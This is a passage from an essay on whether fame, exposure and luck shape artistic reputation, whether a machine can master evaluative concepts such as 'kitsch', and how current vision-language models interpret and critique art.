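The psychologist James Cutting tested whether people like famous paintings partly because they have seen them before. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and it can occur even when people do not remember the earlier exposure. Cutting (2003) took 66 pictures from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who bought his friends' Impressionist works and left them to the French state. He paired each with a similar picture by the same artist, usually from about the same year. He and an assistant spent 20 months searching Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of all 132 pictures, and found 4,232 in 980 books.

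When 166 students chose which picture in each pair they liked better, they picked the more frequently printed one 59% of the time, although they said they recognised under 3% of the pictures. Pictures in the Musée d'Orsay, the Paris museum that now holds much of the collection, were chosen slightly more often than others, but this difference disappeared once Cutting controlled for how often they had been printed.

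Cutting had two arguments against the explanation that authors simply print the better pictures. First, children aged six to nine, who had seen little art, chose the more frequently printed picture only 51% of the time. Second, in a later class, Cutting opened 21 lectures by showing some of the pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, students saw the less frequently printed picture of each pair four times and the other once. They then chose the more frequently printed picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs among the earlier students.

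The children are weak evidence, since Hume would say that they lacked practice. The classroom result is much stronger evidence, because Cutting controlled the exposure himself, and a few seconds of it shifted people's choices by nine percentage points. But he matched the pictures so closely that they differed little in quality, so the result does not show that quality has no effect. His experiment helps explain why one Monet is on more posters than another, but it does not compare Monet with a bad painter.

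In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, Nanay adds that Cutting's students usually answered in less than a second, whereas Wollheim spent an average of two hours in front of a painting before judging it. Nanay also points out that seeing one painting by Alfred Sisley several times made students like that painting more, but this doesn't show how they would judge other Sisleys. To show that exposure shapes taste in general, an experimenter would have to expose people to many early Impressionist works and then test them on ones they had never seen.

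*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the work of Thomas Kinkade, a painter of sentimental landscapes whom critics despise. One called his work "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". The researchers compared him with the Victorian painter John Everett Millais, using lesser-known pictures with similar subjects and colours. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings at different frequencies over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their ratings of Millais did not change significantly, although the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* quotes one of the researchers saying they rose.

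Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. They compare Kinkade's paintings to badly made beer, whose faults a drinker notices only after a few sips. That may be right, but the experiment used only one bad painter, and people might tire of bright, sugary pictures for reasons unrelated to merit. The researchers also considered Armen Eloyan as a second bad painter for a follow-up, but dropped him because his paintings grew on them. Researchers who exclude a bad painter whenever exposure makes people like him cannot discover that exposure sometimes makes people like bad painting.

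### The same songs in eight histories

Nobody can rerun the history of Impressionism to see whether other paintings would have become famous. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a similar experiment with pop music. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly divided into eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

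The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. They measured its unpredictability by the average difference between its shares in every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 8% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another had a difference of six percentage points for that pair. They measured its quality by its share of downloads among participants who could not see the counts.

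In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality still had some effect, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

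This limits prediction in a similar way to Warhol's boxes. A machine that received only the 48 songs would have to make the same forecast for all eight worlds, so it would be wrong about some of them, however well it analysed the music. A few days of download counts would help it more than a better analysis. But "quality" here means popularity with visitors to a website, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. The experiment shows how far luck can separate success from what people like on their own, but not how success compares with what Hume's true judges would say.

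*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed participants reversed popularity rankings, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

### Artists' careers and the Mona Lisa

Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying reputation and success in art*, looked for similar effects in the real art world. They collected the exhibition records of 496,354 artists between 1980 and 2016 and built a network of galleries and museums, linking two institutions whenever an artist exhibited at one and then at the other. An institution scored high on prestige if it had strong links to other institutions that scored high. The calculation used no prices or images, but its ranking closely matched experts' grades of the institutions and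 the prices of work by the artists those institutions showed.

The researchers then compared artists by the average prestige of their first five exhibitions. Among those who started in the top 20% of institutions, 39% were still exhibiting a decade later, against 14% of those who started in the bottom 40%. Among artists with longer careers, 58.6% of those who started high also finished at the top and 0.2% at the bottom. About 10% of those who started low, 240 people, reached the top. They had typically exhibited at a wider range of places early on.

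A simple model could reproduce these careers from the first five exhibitions alone, without any information about what the art looked like. It could predict roughly how prestigious the next museum to show an artist would be, but not which museum it would be.

ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) argues that the data on artists' careers fit two explanations equally well. Early luck may make artists successful, or good galleries may spot good artists early, and those artists may go on to succeed because they are good. Fraiberger and colleagues partly answer this objection. They assume that talent does not depend on where a person was born, yet artists from many countries both start and finish their careers in low-prestige institutions. This is decent evidence that access matters, although countries also differ in their art schools, and so perhaps in how well their artists can paint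 by the time they first exhibit. The career study is more informative about art, but Music Lab gives better evidence about luck because its researchers assigned people to worlds at random.

The Mona Lisa is the best-known case of a work whose reputation grew through a chance event. Writers had praised it since the sixteenth century, and the English critic Walter Pater published a celebrated description of it in 1869, but in the mid-nineteenth century the Louvre's experts valued some paintings by Raphael and Titian well above it. In August 1911 Vincenzo Peruggia, an Italian workman who had worked at the Louvre, stole it. Newspapers around the world printed its picture, and crowds came to look at the empty space on the wall. By the time the police recovered it in Florence in December 1913, many people who had never visited a museum knew what it looked like.

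The Mona Lisa's artistic merit did not improve in the two years it was missing, so the theft must have added fame without adding merit. It is much harder to say how much of the painting's present fame comes from the theft, because we cannot observe what would have happened if Peruggia had stolen a Titian instead. Many other stolen paintings did not become household names, and newspapers may have been interested in this one because people already admired it.

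### A program for scoring originality and influence

Elgammal and Saleh tried to compute which paintings were creative using only images and dates, without titles, artists' names or critics' opinions. For each image, software produced a list of 2,659 numbers, mostly indicating whether the image seemed to contain things like a horse or a cross. The program compared these lists to give every pair of paintings a similarity score.

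The program then set a threshold and applied one rule to each pair. When the later painting resembles the earlier one by more than the threshold, the earlier painting gets credit for influence. When the resemblance falls below the threshold, the later painting gets credit for originality. The further the resemblance is from the threshold, the stronger the link between the two. Credit from a creative painting is worth more than credit from a dull one, so the program has to work out all the scores together:

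C(i) = (1 − α)/N + α × Σ [w(i,j) / W(j)] × C(j)

Here C(i) is the score of painting i, N is the number of paintings, and w(i,j) is the strength of the link that gives i credit over j. W(j) is the total strength of the links that give other paintings credit over j, so j's credit is split among them. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in a similar way. The constant α allows for resemblances that are not due to influence. In their main results, Elgammal and Saleh set it to 0.15, which splits 85% of the credit equally among the paintings and distributes the rest through the links.

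In an invented example, three paintings date from 1880, 1900 and 1910, and the threshold is 0.5. The 1900 painting barely resembles the 1880 one (0.1), and the 1910 painting closely resembles the 1900 one (0.9) but not the 1880 one (0.3). The 1900 painting therefore gets credit for originality relative to the 1880 one and for influence on the 1910 one. The scores are 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32, in order of date.

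Elgammal and Saleh ran the program on 1,710 works from one online collection and 62,254 from another, WikiArt. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored very high for its period. *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* had the highest score between 1904 and 1911, and Kazimir Malevich's abstract paintings led in 1915. One surprisingly high score revealed that the collection had dated a grid painting by Mondrian to 1910, about 26 years too early, which made it appear far ahead of its time.

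That error suggested a test, in which the researchers gave paintings false dates and ran the program again. When they moved Impressionist paintings back to around 1600, the scores rose by 14.7% on average. Neoclassical paintings, which revive older styles, gained only 5.8%, and Baroque paintings lost 10.2% when moved forward to around 1900. These results show that the program does what its designers intended, but not that its scores match the judgements of art historians, because the researchers had no expert ranking to compare them with and relied on well-known examples.

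Among 5,256 religious paintings, the program scored Leonardo's *Last Supper* lower than earlier versions of the scene by Andrea del Castagno and Domenico Ghirlandaio. It treated the painting as another picture of people at a long table. It did not measure what admirers praise in Leonardo's version, such as how each disciple reacts to the news of a betrayal.

The program also treats resemblance as a sign of influence, although two painters' works may look alike because both painters learned from the same teacher, or from a picture missing from the collection. It would give two works with the same date and appearance the same score, whatever their makers meant by them. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the newest works have no successors in the network, so the program can score them only for novelty. It therefore cannot distinguish new works that are what Kant called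 original nonsense from those that will start a movement.

### Ranking paintings by predicted appeal

Eva Cetinic and colleagues instead ranked WikiArt paintings by the aesthetic score a neural network predicted for each. *Understanding and Creating Art with AI* (2021) notes that this work also covered the images' sentiment and memorability. This kind of ranking doesn't need dates or a network of influences. It estimates how much people would enjoy looking at a picture, which is closer to aesthetic value than to artistic value. Elgammal and Saleh's program would give a 1990 copy of *The Scream* a low score for originality, while an aesthetic predictor should score it about as high as the original.

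Both projects used software that is now old, but newer scoring models mostly follow the second approach. *ArtiMuse* (2025) matched people's ratings better than its rivals on nearly every measure across several image collections. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) trains a model on people's choices between pairs of works.

Predicting ratings more accurately does not bring these models closer to the canon. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers have used to select attractive images for training image generators. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the WikiArt images but 73% of those that scored 6.5 or more. Two painters of pretty Paris streets, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, reached that score with 208 of 214 works and 168 of 170 works respectively. Works by Picasso,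 Warhol and Salvador Dalí, who were far more influential, scored lower. This is a failure only if the scores are supposed to measure greatness, and they may be quite a good guide to what most people would hang at home.

A reward model is trained on preference data to score outputs, and developers then train another model to produce outputs that score higher. *Position* (2025) tested a reward model called HPSv3 on about 10,000 real paintings. Their average score would have placed them tenth out of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators, below most modern ones. To check that unfamiliar content did not explain the low score, *Position* used a separate model to compare the paintings with their captions, and they matched almost perfectly. This shows that the captions were accurate, but not that HPSv3 correctly identified what the paintings showed. Whether or not it did, training a generator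 to raise its HPSv3 score would do little to steer it towards images like these paintings.

*Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) describes a network built to identify great paintings directly, trained on 560 paintings and tested on 240. The researchers labelled a painting as great using facts such as whether the most visited museums collect its artist. By this standard, 685 of the 800 paintings were great, so a program that always answered "great" would be right about 86% of the time. The larger problem is that a network that learned these labels perfectly would have learned which artists big museums collect, and would count a failed sketch by Picasso as great.

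### Fame, merit and importance

When people call a work great, they may mean that it is famous, that it is good as art, or that it is important because later art would have been different without it. These qualities often occur together, but a work can have one without the others. Kinkade was famous, but critics thought his paintings were terrible. *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* would have been unimportant if it had burned before it could influence later art. A song that most people liked when they judged it on their own could become unpopular in one of the Music Lab worlds because the first few visitors happened to download something else.

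Merit, fame and importance also affect one another. Merit helps a work survive long enough to become famous, and fame can make it important. In 1919 Duchamp drew a moustache on a postcard of the Mona Lisa, a joke that depended on people recognising the picture. Historians now discuss the Mona Lisa partly because of how later artists used it.

A model trained on what people say will learn from text that mixes all of this together, because writers rarely specify which kind of greatness they mean. They also write far more about famous works than about obscure ones of equal merit. If each Music Lab world had produced its own reviews, histories and lists of classic songs, and developers had trained a language model on each world's writing, the eight models would name different songs as great, even though every world had the same songs. Each model might reliably identify the songs that were famous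 in its own world.

Text gives some help in separating a work's merit from its fame and influence. People call works overrated and underrated, which makes sense only if fame and merit can differ. Critics explain why they dislike a bestseller, and historians describe clumsy paintings that started a movement. A language model can learn from such remarks, whereas a record of which picture people preferred leaves them out. Confusing fame with merit does the least harm with old masters, where the two have had centuries to converge, and the most with new works, which have no fame yet and have had no time to influence anyone.

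## Whether an outsider can master a culture's evaluative concepts

Critics usually call a painting elegant or daring, or gaudy, banal or kitsch, rather than just good or bad, and a model that learns from criticism has to learn these words. Each of them expresses a thick concept, which describes and evaluates at once. Someone who calls a painting gaudy describes its colours and finds fault with it. Philosophers call "good" and "bad" thin because they evaluate a painting while barely describing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985. He held that the facts determine whether a thick concept applies, and that applying one usually gives people a reason to act, such as not buying the gaudy painting.

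Some philosophers argue that nobody can master a thick concept from the outside. If they are right, a machine could process every recorded use of the word "kitsch" and still misapply it to something new.

### The concept of kitsch

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) traces the word "kitsch" to Munich, where painters and art dealers used it around 1870 for cheap artistic goods. People now apply it to garden gnomes, Neuschwanstein Castle and sentimental songs. In *Kitsch and Art*, Kulka proposes that kitsch depicts something emotionally charged, makes it instantly identifiable, and does not substantially enrich people's associations with it. A fridge magnet of the Eiffel Tower fits this description well. Its owner recognises the tower at once and remembers being happy in Paris, but does not see the tower in a new way.

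Schmalzried (2024), in *The Antinomy of Kitsch*, lists many features of kitsch, including cute animals, idyllic landscapes, stereotypes and a simple message, but regards them as typical rather than necessary or sufficient. These features all make it easy for a great many people to feel familiar emotions and to enjoy having them. The emotions need not be sweet, since a James Bond film can do the same with bravery and the thirst for revenge. Jeff Koons's sculptures have plenty of the typical features, but Schmalzried argues that they are kitschy without being kitsch, because their main function is to make viewers reflect on kitsch. Someone who had learned the word only from souvenirs could therefore fail to recognise the film as kitsch and wrongly apply the word to the sculptures.

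### McDowell's argument

The usual source for the argument against outsiders is John McDowell's paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Applied to kitsch, it runs as follows:

- The things that are kitsch share no pattern that anyone could state without using evaluative words.
- To apply "kitsch" correctly to new things, a person must therefore grasp the point of the word, meaning what its users care about when they use it.
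- To grasp the point, she must enter into the outlook of those users.
- A detached outsider will therefore go wrong on new cases, however many old ones she has studied.

Simon Blackburn called the claim that there is no neutral pattern "shapelessness". Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects the examples philosophers use to support it. Margaret Little points out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. It is hard to say what separates these cases without using the word "cruel". Simon Kirchin adds that further facts can keep reversing a verdict. Refusing to share chocolate with a child may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings.

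McDowell's own claims were more cautious than the four steps suggest. He argued against philosophers such as R. M. Hare, who thought a thick word combines a neutral description with an attitude. On Hare's view, an outsider could learn the description, ignore the attitude and still apply the word perfectly. McDowell replied that there may be no such description to learn. He did not prove that there is none, and Väyrynen found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature.

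### Whether the examples share a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that the things an evaluative word applies to must share a pattern. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their reasoning. People have finite minds and learn a word from a finite number of examples, yet they can apply it to new things. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which learners pick up even if they cannot say what it is. The common feature may not be a single ordinary one. If some kitsch objects are cute, some are nostalgic and the rest are patriotic, then what they share is being cute, nostalgic or patriotic, and a learner could pick that up.

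Tsu finds this unconvincing for several reasons. Jay Garfield doubted that people could learn a pattern so complicated that nobody has managed to write it down. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. On John Horty's account, competence with a word is knowledge of generalisations that have exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. A follower of McDowell can also say that a community's response to the cases unites them. Tsu imagines a man in China who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer recognises filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such dances and notice everything they have in common without understanding why anyone calls them pious.

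These replies show that a word can work without a feature common to everything it covers, but they are much weaker evidence that a machine could not learn the word. Developers have trained neural networks to recognise horses in photographs, although nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a horse, so Garfield's doubt has little force here. Such networks are also good at learning what typical members of a category look like. A program might learn that big-eyed porcelain puppies are usually kitsch and that a puppy by Koons is an exception. To show that a machine could not learn such a word, McDowell's supporters need the exceptions to be unlimited, as in the chocolate example, and to follow no pattern except the concern behind the word.

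Väyrynen argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not specific to evaluation. Philosophers struggle to define even "horse" or "red" in independent terms, and "painful" seems to resist definition in the same way. If the lack of a neutral definition stopped outsiders from learning "kitsch", it should also stop them from learning "horse". McDowell might welcome the comparison, since he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire in learning the rule. But a pocket calculator can continue the series without those inclinations. McDowell could answer that the calculator succeeds only because people who already shared the practice designed it to. That is a fair answer, but it is consistent with a machine continuing a practice correctly once insiders have shaped it, and insiders' verdicts also shape a language model.

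### Predicting an attitude without sharing it

Even if there is a pattern, people's attitudes may be part of it. Blackburn imagines a group who despise fat people and say "fat" with a sneer. They might exempt the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him so much. An outsider who knew only people's weights would wrongly expect the group to sneer at him. To predict the exemption, she has to know whom they admire, but she could learn that from their newspapers and record collections without sharing their contempt for fat people.

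Roberts, in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, describes another way an outsider could fail even if a neutral pattern exists. Some set of neutral features might settle every case but be so hard to detect that an outsider would be very unlikely to find it without engaging with the insiders' evaluations. On this account, her chance of success depends on how many examples she has and how good she is at finding patterns. A machine may have far more examples than any anthropologist could collect.

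Williams accepted McDowell's argument but thought an ethnographer could understand a concept without adopting it. If she studies a community that prizes chastity, she must "grasp imaginatively" why its members care about it to work out what they would call chaste. She does not have to start caring about chastity herself, just as a Catholic expert in Rabbinical law can apply that law without accepting it. Someone who thinks "kitsch" is a snob's word can still use it to sort the items in a gift shop.

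McDowell's argument therefore supports only the claim that an outsider must imagine the insiders' outlook. Whether a machine can do this depends on what imagining involves. If it means having the insiders' feelings in a muted or pretended form, a machine without feelings can't do it, but if it means working out what someone with those concerns would say, a machine that does this reliably meets the requirement. Schmalzried is even more permissive, and suggests that a person might call something kitschy without feeling its appeal, by observing that a suitable audience enjoys it in the right way. When there is no audience, the person could look for the typical features of kitsch and infer how an audience would react.

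*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and lack a stable one of their own. This alone would not disqualify them as ethnographers, since someone who has studied three societies can answer from the perspective of each. But the paper also reports that the preferences models express can change a great deal with the wording of the question. An ethnographer whose account of chastity changed in this way would not understand the concept well.

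### What correct use of "kitsch" would show

Suppose a program sorted thousands of new objects into kitsch and not kitsch as well as art critics do. McDowell's argument implies that a detached outsider would fail at this task, so either the argument is wrong or the program is not a detached outsider.

A language model is arguably not an outsider in McDowell's sense. His outsider has neutral descriptions of some objects and knows which of them insiders call kitsch. A language model's training text also contains insiders' complaints that a song is manipulative, jokes about gnomes and defences of Gustav Klimt, and the model could learn the point of the word from these. An image classifier trained only on photographs labelled "kitsch" or "not kitsch" would be much closer to McDowell's outsider, and its success would be better evidence against him.

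The choice of test objects also matters, because a program that had learned only the typical look of kitsch could do well on souvenirs but badly on a kitschy obituary or marriage proposal, two of Schmalzried's examples. If it judged those correctly too, it would have learned something closer to what people object to in kitsch.

Claims that some conceptual ability is beyond statistical learning have failed before. "Tigers are striped" is true in principle, because stripes belong to being a tiger, while "cars have radios" is true only because most cars have them. Some researchers had argued that people's sensitivity to this difference could not be learned. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language*, found that earlier language models captured how common a feature was but struggled with this distinction,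 while GPT-4 succeeded. The result does not refute McDowell, because the distinction is not evaluative, but it is a reason not to treat the failures of one generation of models as proof that text lacks the necessary information.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it groups cases by an evaluative concept. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading a feature from a model's internal numbers. It used one probe for each of six moral categories, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. The six probes were more closely related to one another than those for a matched set of non-moral concepts, but they did not merge into a single detector of moral content. The model had apparently learned some of the structure of people's moral vocabulary. However, a probe can show that information is present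 without showing that the model uses it to answer questions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly argues that a model can give the right answers in moral cases without any understanding or concern.

### Disagreement among insiders

The argument about outsiders assumes that insiders agree on what is kitsch. Klinge and colleagues tested this with ten short stories that had placed in a fiction competition. They had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each one. Sixty participants, who did not know where the stories came from, chose the kitschier story in each pair. They picked the AI's story in 50.7% of 485 votes.

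The even split hid a sharp disagreement about what "kitsch" means. Some participants defined it as sentimental or emotionally manipulative, and others as easy to take in, both of which match academic definitions. The rest thought it meant bad art, or something quirky that appeals to a niche taste. In a second study, 101 new participants chose one of these four definitions before voting. Those who chose emotional content judged the AI's story kitschier in 85.1% of their votes, while those who chose bad art did so in only 31.8%.

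How people defined kitsch also affected whether they held it against a story. People who took kitsch to mean bad art had a 28.6% probability of enjoying the AI's story more than the human one when they judged the AI's story kitschier, and a 90.7% probability when they judged the human story kitschier. Among people who took kitsch to mean easy reading, the probability rose from 52% to 80%, so they hardly seem to use the word as a criticism.

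A machine trained on all the votes in the first study together would rate the two kinds of story as about equally kitschy, though neither the sentimentality group nor the bad-art group did. To apply the concept to new stories, it would have to separate the groups and identify whose judgement it was meant to give, as would a human newcomer. The study used only ten pairs of stories and readers recruited online. Professional critics might agree more closely, but then they would be the insiders whose use of the word the machine has to match.

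### First-hand experience

Wollheim's acquaintance principle raises a different difficulty for outsiders. It holds that aesthetic judgements must be based on first-hand experience, and that one person can pass them to another only within very narrow limits. Ordinary speech gives the principle some support. "The film is three hours long, though I haven't seen it" is a normal remark, but "the film is beautiful, though I haven't seen it" sounds wrong, and most people would correct it to "apparently the film is beautiful".

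Philosophers who trust aesthetic testimony reply that people rely on it constantly, for instance when they choose a film from its reviews. It also seems reasonable to believe that Phidias's statue of Zeus at Olympia was magnificent, although nobody has seen it for some fifteen centuries. Robert Hopkins distinguishes two reasons why such beliefs might still be defective. Testimony might fail to give people knowledge of beauty, or it might give them that knowledge while a norm forbids them to use it, much as the rules of a crossword forbid solvers to copy the answers. Aaron Meskin, one of the researchers behind the Kinkade experiment, argues instead that testimony about art is often unreliable, because many people judge badly and it is hard to tell which ones.

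These explanations have different consequences for a machine that works from text. If witnesses are unreliable, that is a practical problem the machine could reduce by comparing thousands of critics. A norm that people should make up their own minds would not stop it from knowing that a painting is beautiful. The machine would be limited to reports of other people's opinions only if testimony could not transmit this knowledge at all, and even then it could predict those opinions.

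Someone who has only read about Vermeer's *View of Delft* can know that he painted it around 1660, that the nearest buildings lie in shade while sunlight catches the roofs behind them, and that admirers praise this effect. But she does not know exactly which yellow he used for the roofs or how strongly it stands out. Isenberg argued that a critic's words direct readers to a quality they can fully identify only by looking, so this reader may not know quite what the admirers mean. She also cannot notice a merit that no critic has mentioned, or catch a critic's mistake in describing the picture. A vision-language model with a good photograph can at least look for such merits and mistakes, whether or not it experiences anything when it does.

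### Understanding why a work is good

A reader who accepts that *View of Delft* is beautiful may still not understand why. On Hills's account, which Kubala discusses, a person who understands why a work is good must be able to answer new questions about it and must base her own evaluation on the reasons it is good. A machine that knew the critics' reasons but based its verdict on a count of favourable reviews would not meet this standard.

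Hills ties understanding to explanation. One objection is that nobody can put into words what makes a great painting great, so on this account nobody could understand it. Hills replies that even saying a work "gives us a new way of seeing" expresses a little understanding. Kubala finds this reply plausible but would prefer to separate understanding from explanation. That seems wise, because the remark fits thousands of paintings and does not distinguish Vermeer from Picasso. A viewer might also grasp what makes *View of Delft* good without being able to say it.

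Other critics deny that understanding is what people should want from art. The writer Lydia Davis found satisfaction in letting parts of Joan Mitchell's painting *Les Bluets* remain mysterious, and came to think that some of its force came from resisting explanation. Kubala suggests that Davis had understood something about why the painting is good. If so, a machine that confidently explained every detail of *Les Bluets* would be wrong about it. The art historian James Elkins complained that learning about paintings was slowly destroying his ability to respond to them with full emotion. His experience suggests that people can become less able to feel a painting's value as they get better at explaining it.

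### Fluency without practice

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in the language of a practice, gained by talking to experts, without the ability to carry it out. After decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, Collins could discuss their work in detail, though he had never built a detector or analysed its data.

They tested this kind of fluency with an imitation game, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge who has some ability sends written questions to two hidden people. One shares the ability and answers honestly, while the other lacks it and pretends to have it. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has interactional expertise. In one version, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges with normal vision had great difficulty identifying them. When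 people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison, also did badly at pretending to have it.

Collins and Evans attributed the results to the conversations people had grown up with. Colour-blind people spend their lives among others who talk about colour, but most people rarely hear anyone discuss what it is like to be colour-blind or to have perfect pitch. In a further test, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven technical questions. Nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven could not decide which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins's were.

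The colour-blind players are most relevant to art because they could talk convincingly about experiences they had never had. A machine might likewise discuss the yellow in *View of Delft* as Vermeer's admirers do. But these players lacked only part of one sense and shared almost everything else with the judges, including a human body and childhood. Their success does not show how fluent someone could become without any of these things. That question bears on Robert French's argument that some ordinary answers depend on associations people build up over a lifetime.

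Collins and Evans also thought that reading was a poor substitute for conversation. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that claimed evidence of gravitational waves. Specialists ignored it because they had stopped taking his claims seriously, but it looked like any other paper, and someone who knew the field only from its journals could not have known that they dismissed it. Art criticism has the same problem, since catalogue essays praise nearly everything and curators keep their doubts for private conversation. Collins later argued that computers would not become fully fluent without a place in human society. Language models are better placed than a reader of journals because their training text includes a lot of informal talk from the internet, but not everything that curators say in private is written down.

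Human visitors to museums have to learn how to talk about what they see. According to Hullman and colleagues, modern visitors combine two habits of interpretation. They treat a work as evidence of the circumstances that produced it, as when historians connect the subdued colours and sharp finish of Dutch still lifes with the wealth and morals of Dutch society, and they look to it for some truth about people in general. Interest in who made a work is not universal either, since audiences enjoyed epic poems that reciters had handed down without a known author. Lacking an inborn human sense of how to interpret art therefore does not by itself prevent a machine from doing so. A machine could still be at a disadvantage if people learn these habits mainly by visiting museums and arguing with friends about what they saw.

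### Which abilities are at risk

McDowell's argument mainly casts doubt on whether a machine can extend a culture's judgements to new cases. It casts doubt on whether a machine can predict insiders' verdicts only in those cases, since a program can repeat familiar verdicts without grasping their point. The argument is strongest against a machine that has only neutral descriptions or unexplained labels, and much weaker against one that has learned from the insiders' own arguments.

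The acquaintance principle does not rule out predicting judgements of value. If understanding why a painting is good requires seeing it, a machine that takes in only text could repeat critics' explanations but not find its own, and it would extend their judgements badly to paintings that nobody had described. On Hills's account, explaining a verdict also requires that the machine's verdict depend on the reasons it gives.

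Interactional expertise makes an outsider more likely to succeed at predicting, explaining and extending a culture's evaluative judgements, at least in conversation, but it does not help the outsider value what the culture values. For example, a colour-blind person may describe the reds of a sunset well enough to convince a judge that they can see them, and still have no wish to look at them.

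## How well current models interpret art in its cultural setting

Philosophers have not settled whether a model trained on what members of a culture write can explain their judgements and extend them to new works. Researchers have begun to test this by showing a vision-language model a painting, or giving a language model a story, and comparing its answer with what experts say. Most tests measure how well a model interprets a work, and only a few have it judge how good the work is. Interpretation matters for judgements of value because a critic who misunderstands a painting can rarely explain why it is good. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

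### Panofsky's levels

The art historian Erwin Panofsky described three levels of understanding a picture in *Studies in Iconology* (1939), and researchers now use them to test AI models. Eugène Delacroix's painting of Medea illustrates them. In pre-iconographic description, a viewer needs only everyday experience to recognise a woman in a cave, clutching two children and holding a dagger. In iconographic analysis, the viewer uses knowledge of Greek myth to identify the subject as Medea, who murders her children to spite their father. In iconological interpretation, the viewer asks what the picture reveals about the culture that produced it, such as why a Romantic painter chose the moment before the murder. Answering that requires knowledge beyond the picture and the myth.

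In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, Padó and Thomas (2025) showed 38 artworks, without their titles, to three small models that anyone can download. They asked eight questions about each work, from what kind of object it was to its emotions and symbols, and assessed the answers by hand. The models described the contents well but did worse as the questions required more interpretation. One model identified the blade in a painting of Medea but still interpreted the picture as being about motherly love.

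Padó and Thomas suggest that one model's developers may have trained it to avoid describing violence. But the models made similar mistakes with peaceful pictures, so Padó and Thomas also suggest, more generally, that the models probably learned mostly from photographs. In photographs, a mother holding her children usually means affection, and the models failed when a story reversed that meaning. They also contradicted themselves. One called a stormy landscape by Camille Corot tranquil in one answer and negative in the next.

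### Art criticism in six traditions

In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) divided Panofsky's three levels into five: visual perception, technique, cultural symbolism, historical context and philosophical aesthetics. They used 294 artworks, about 50 each from the Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian traditions. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote a critique of each work covering all five levels. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each critique with an expert's critique of the same work and scored the model's critique from 1 to 5 on coverage of the levels, fit with the culture, depth of interpretation, factual accuracy and quality of writing.

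Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 4.27, and DeepSeek-VL2 the lowest, 3.01. All the models wrote fluently, and they differed most in depth. DeepSeek-VL2, for example, scored 3.50 for coverage but only 2.64 for depth. One model gave generic praise to a farewell scene by the Ming-dynasty painter Shen Zhou, while the expert identified particular brushstrokes and explained the conventions behind them. Models often used terms such as "ink technique" without pointing to examples in the painting.

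Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding declines from description to interpretation. The models' scores support this only indirectly, because none measures description alone. The decline also nearly disappears in the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.49 for coverage and 4.38 for depth. Its lowest score was 3.56, for accuracy. GPT-5 ranked fifth overall but was the most accurate, at 3.85. A model could therefore write an interpretation that the judge considered deep but that got some facts wrong, and a reader new to the tradition would have trouble noticing the errors.

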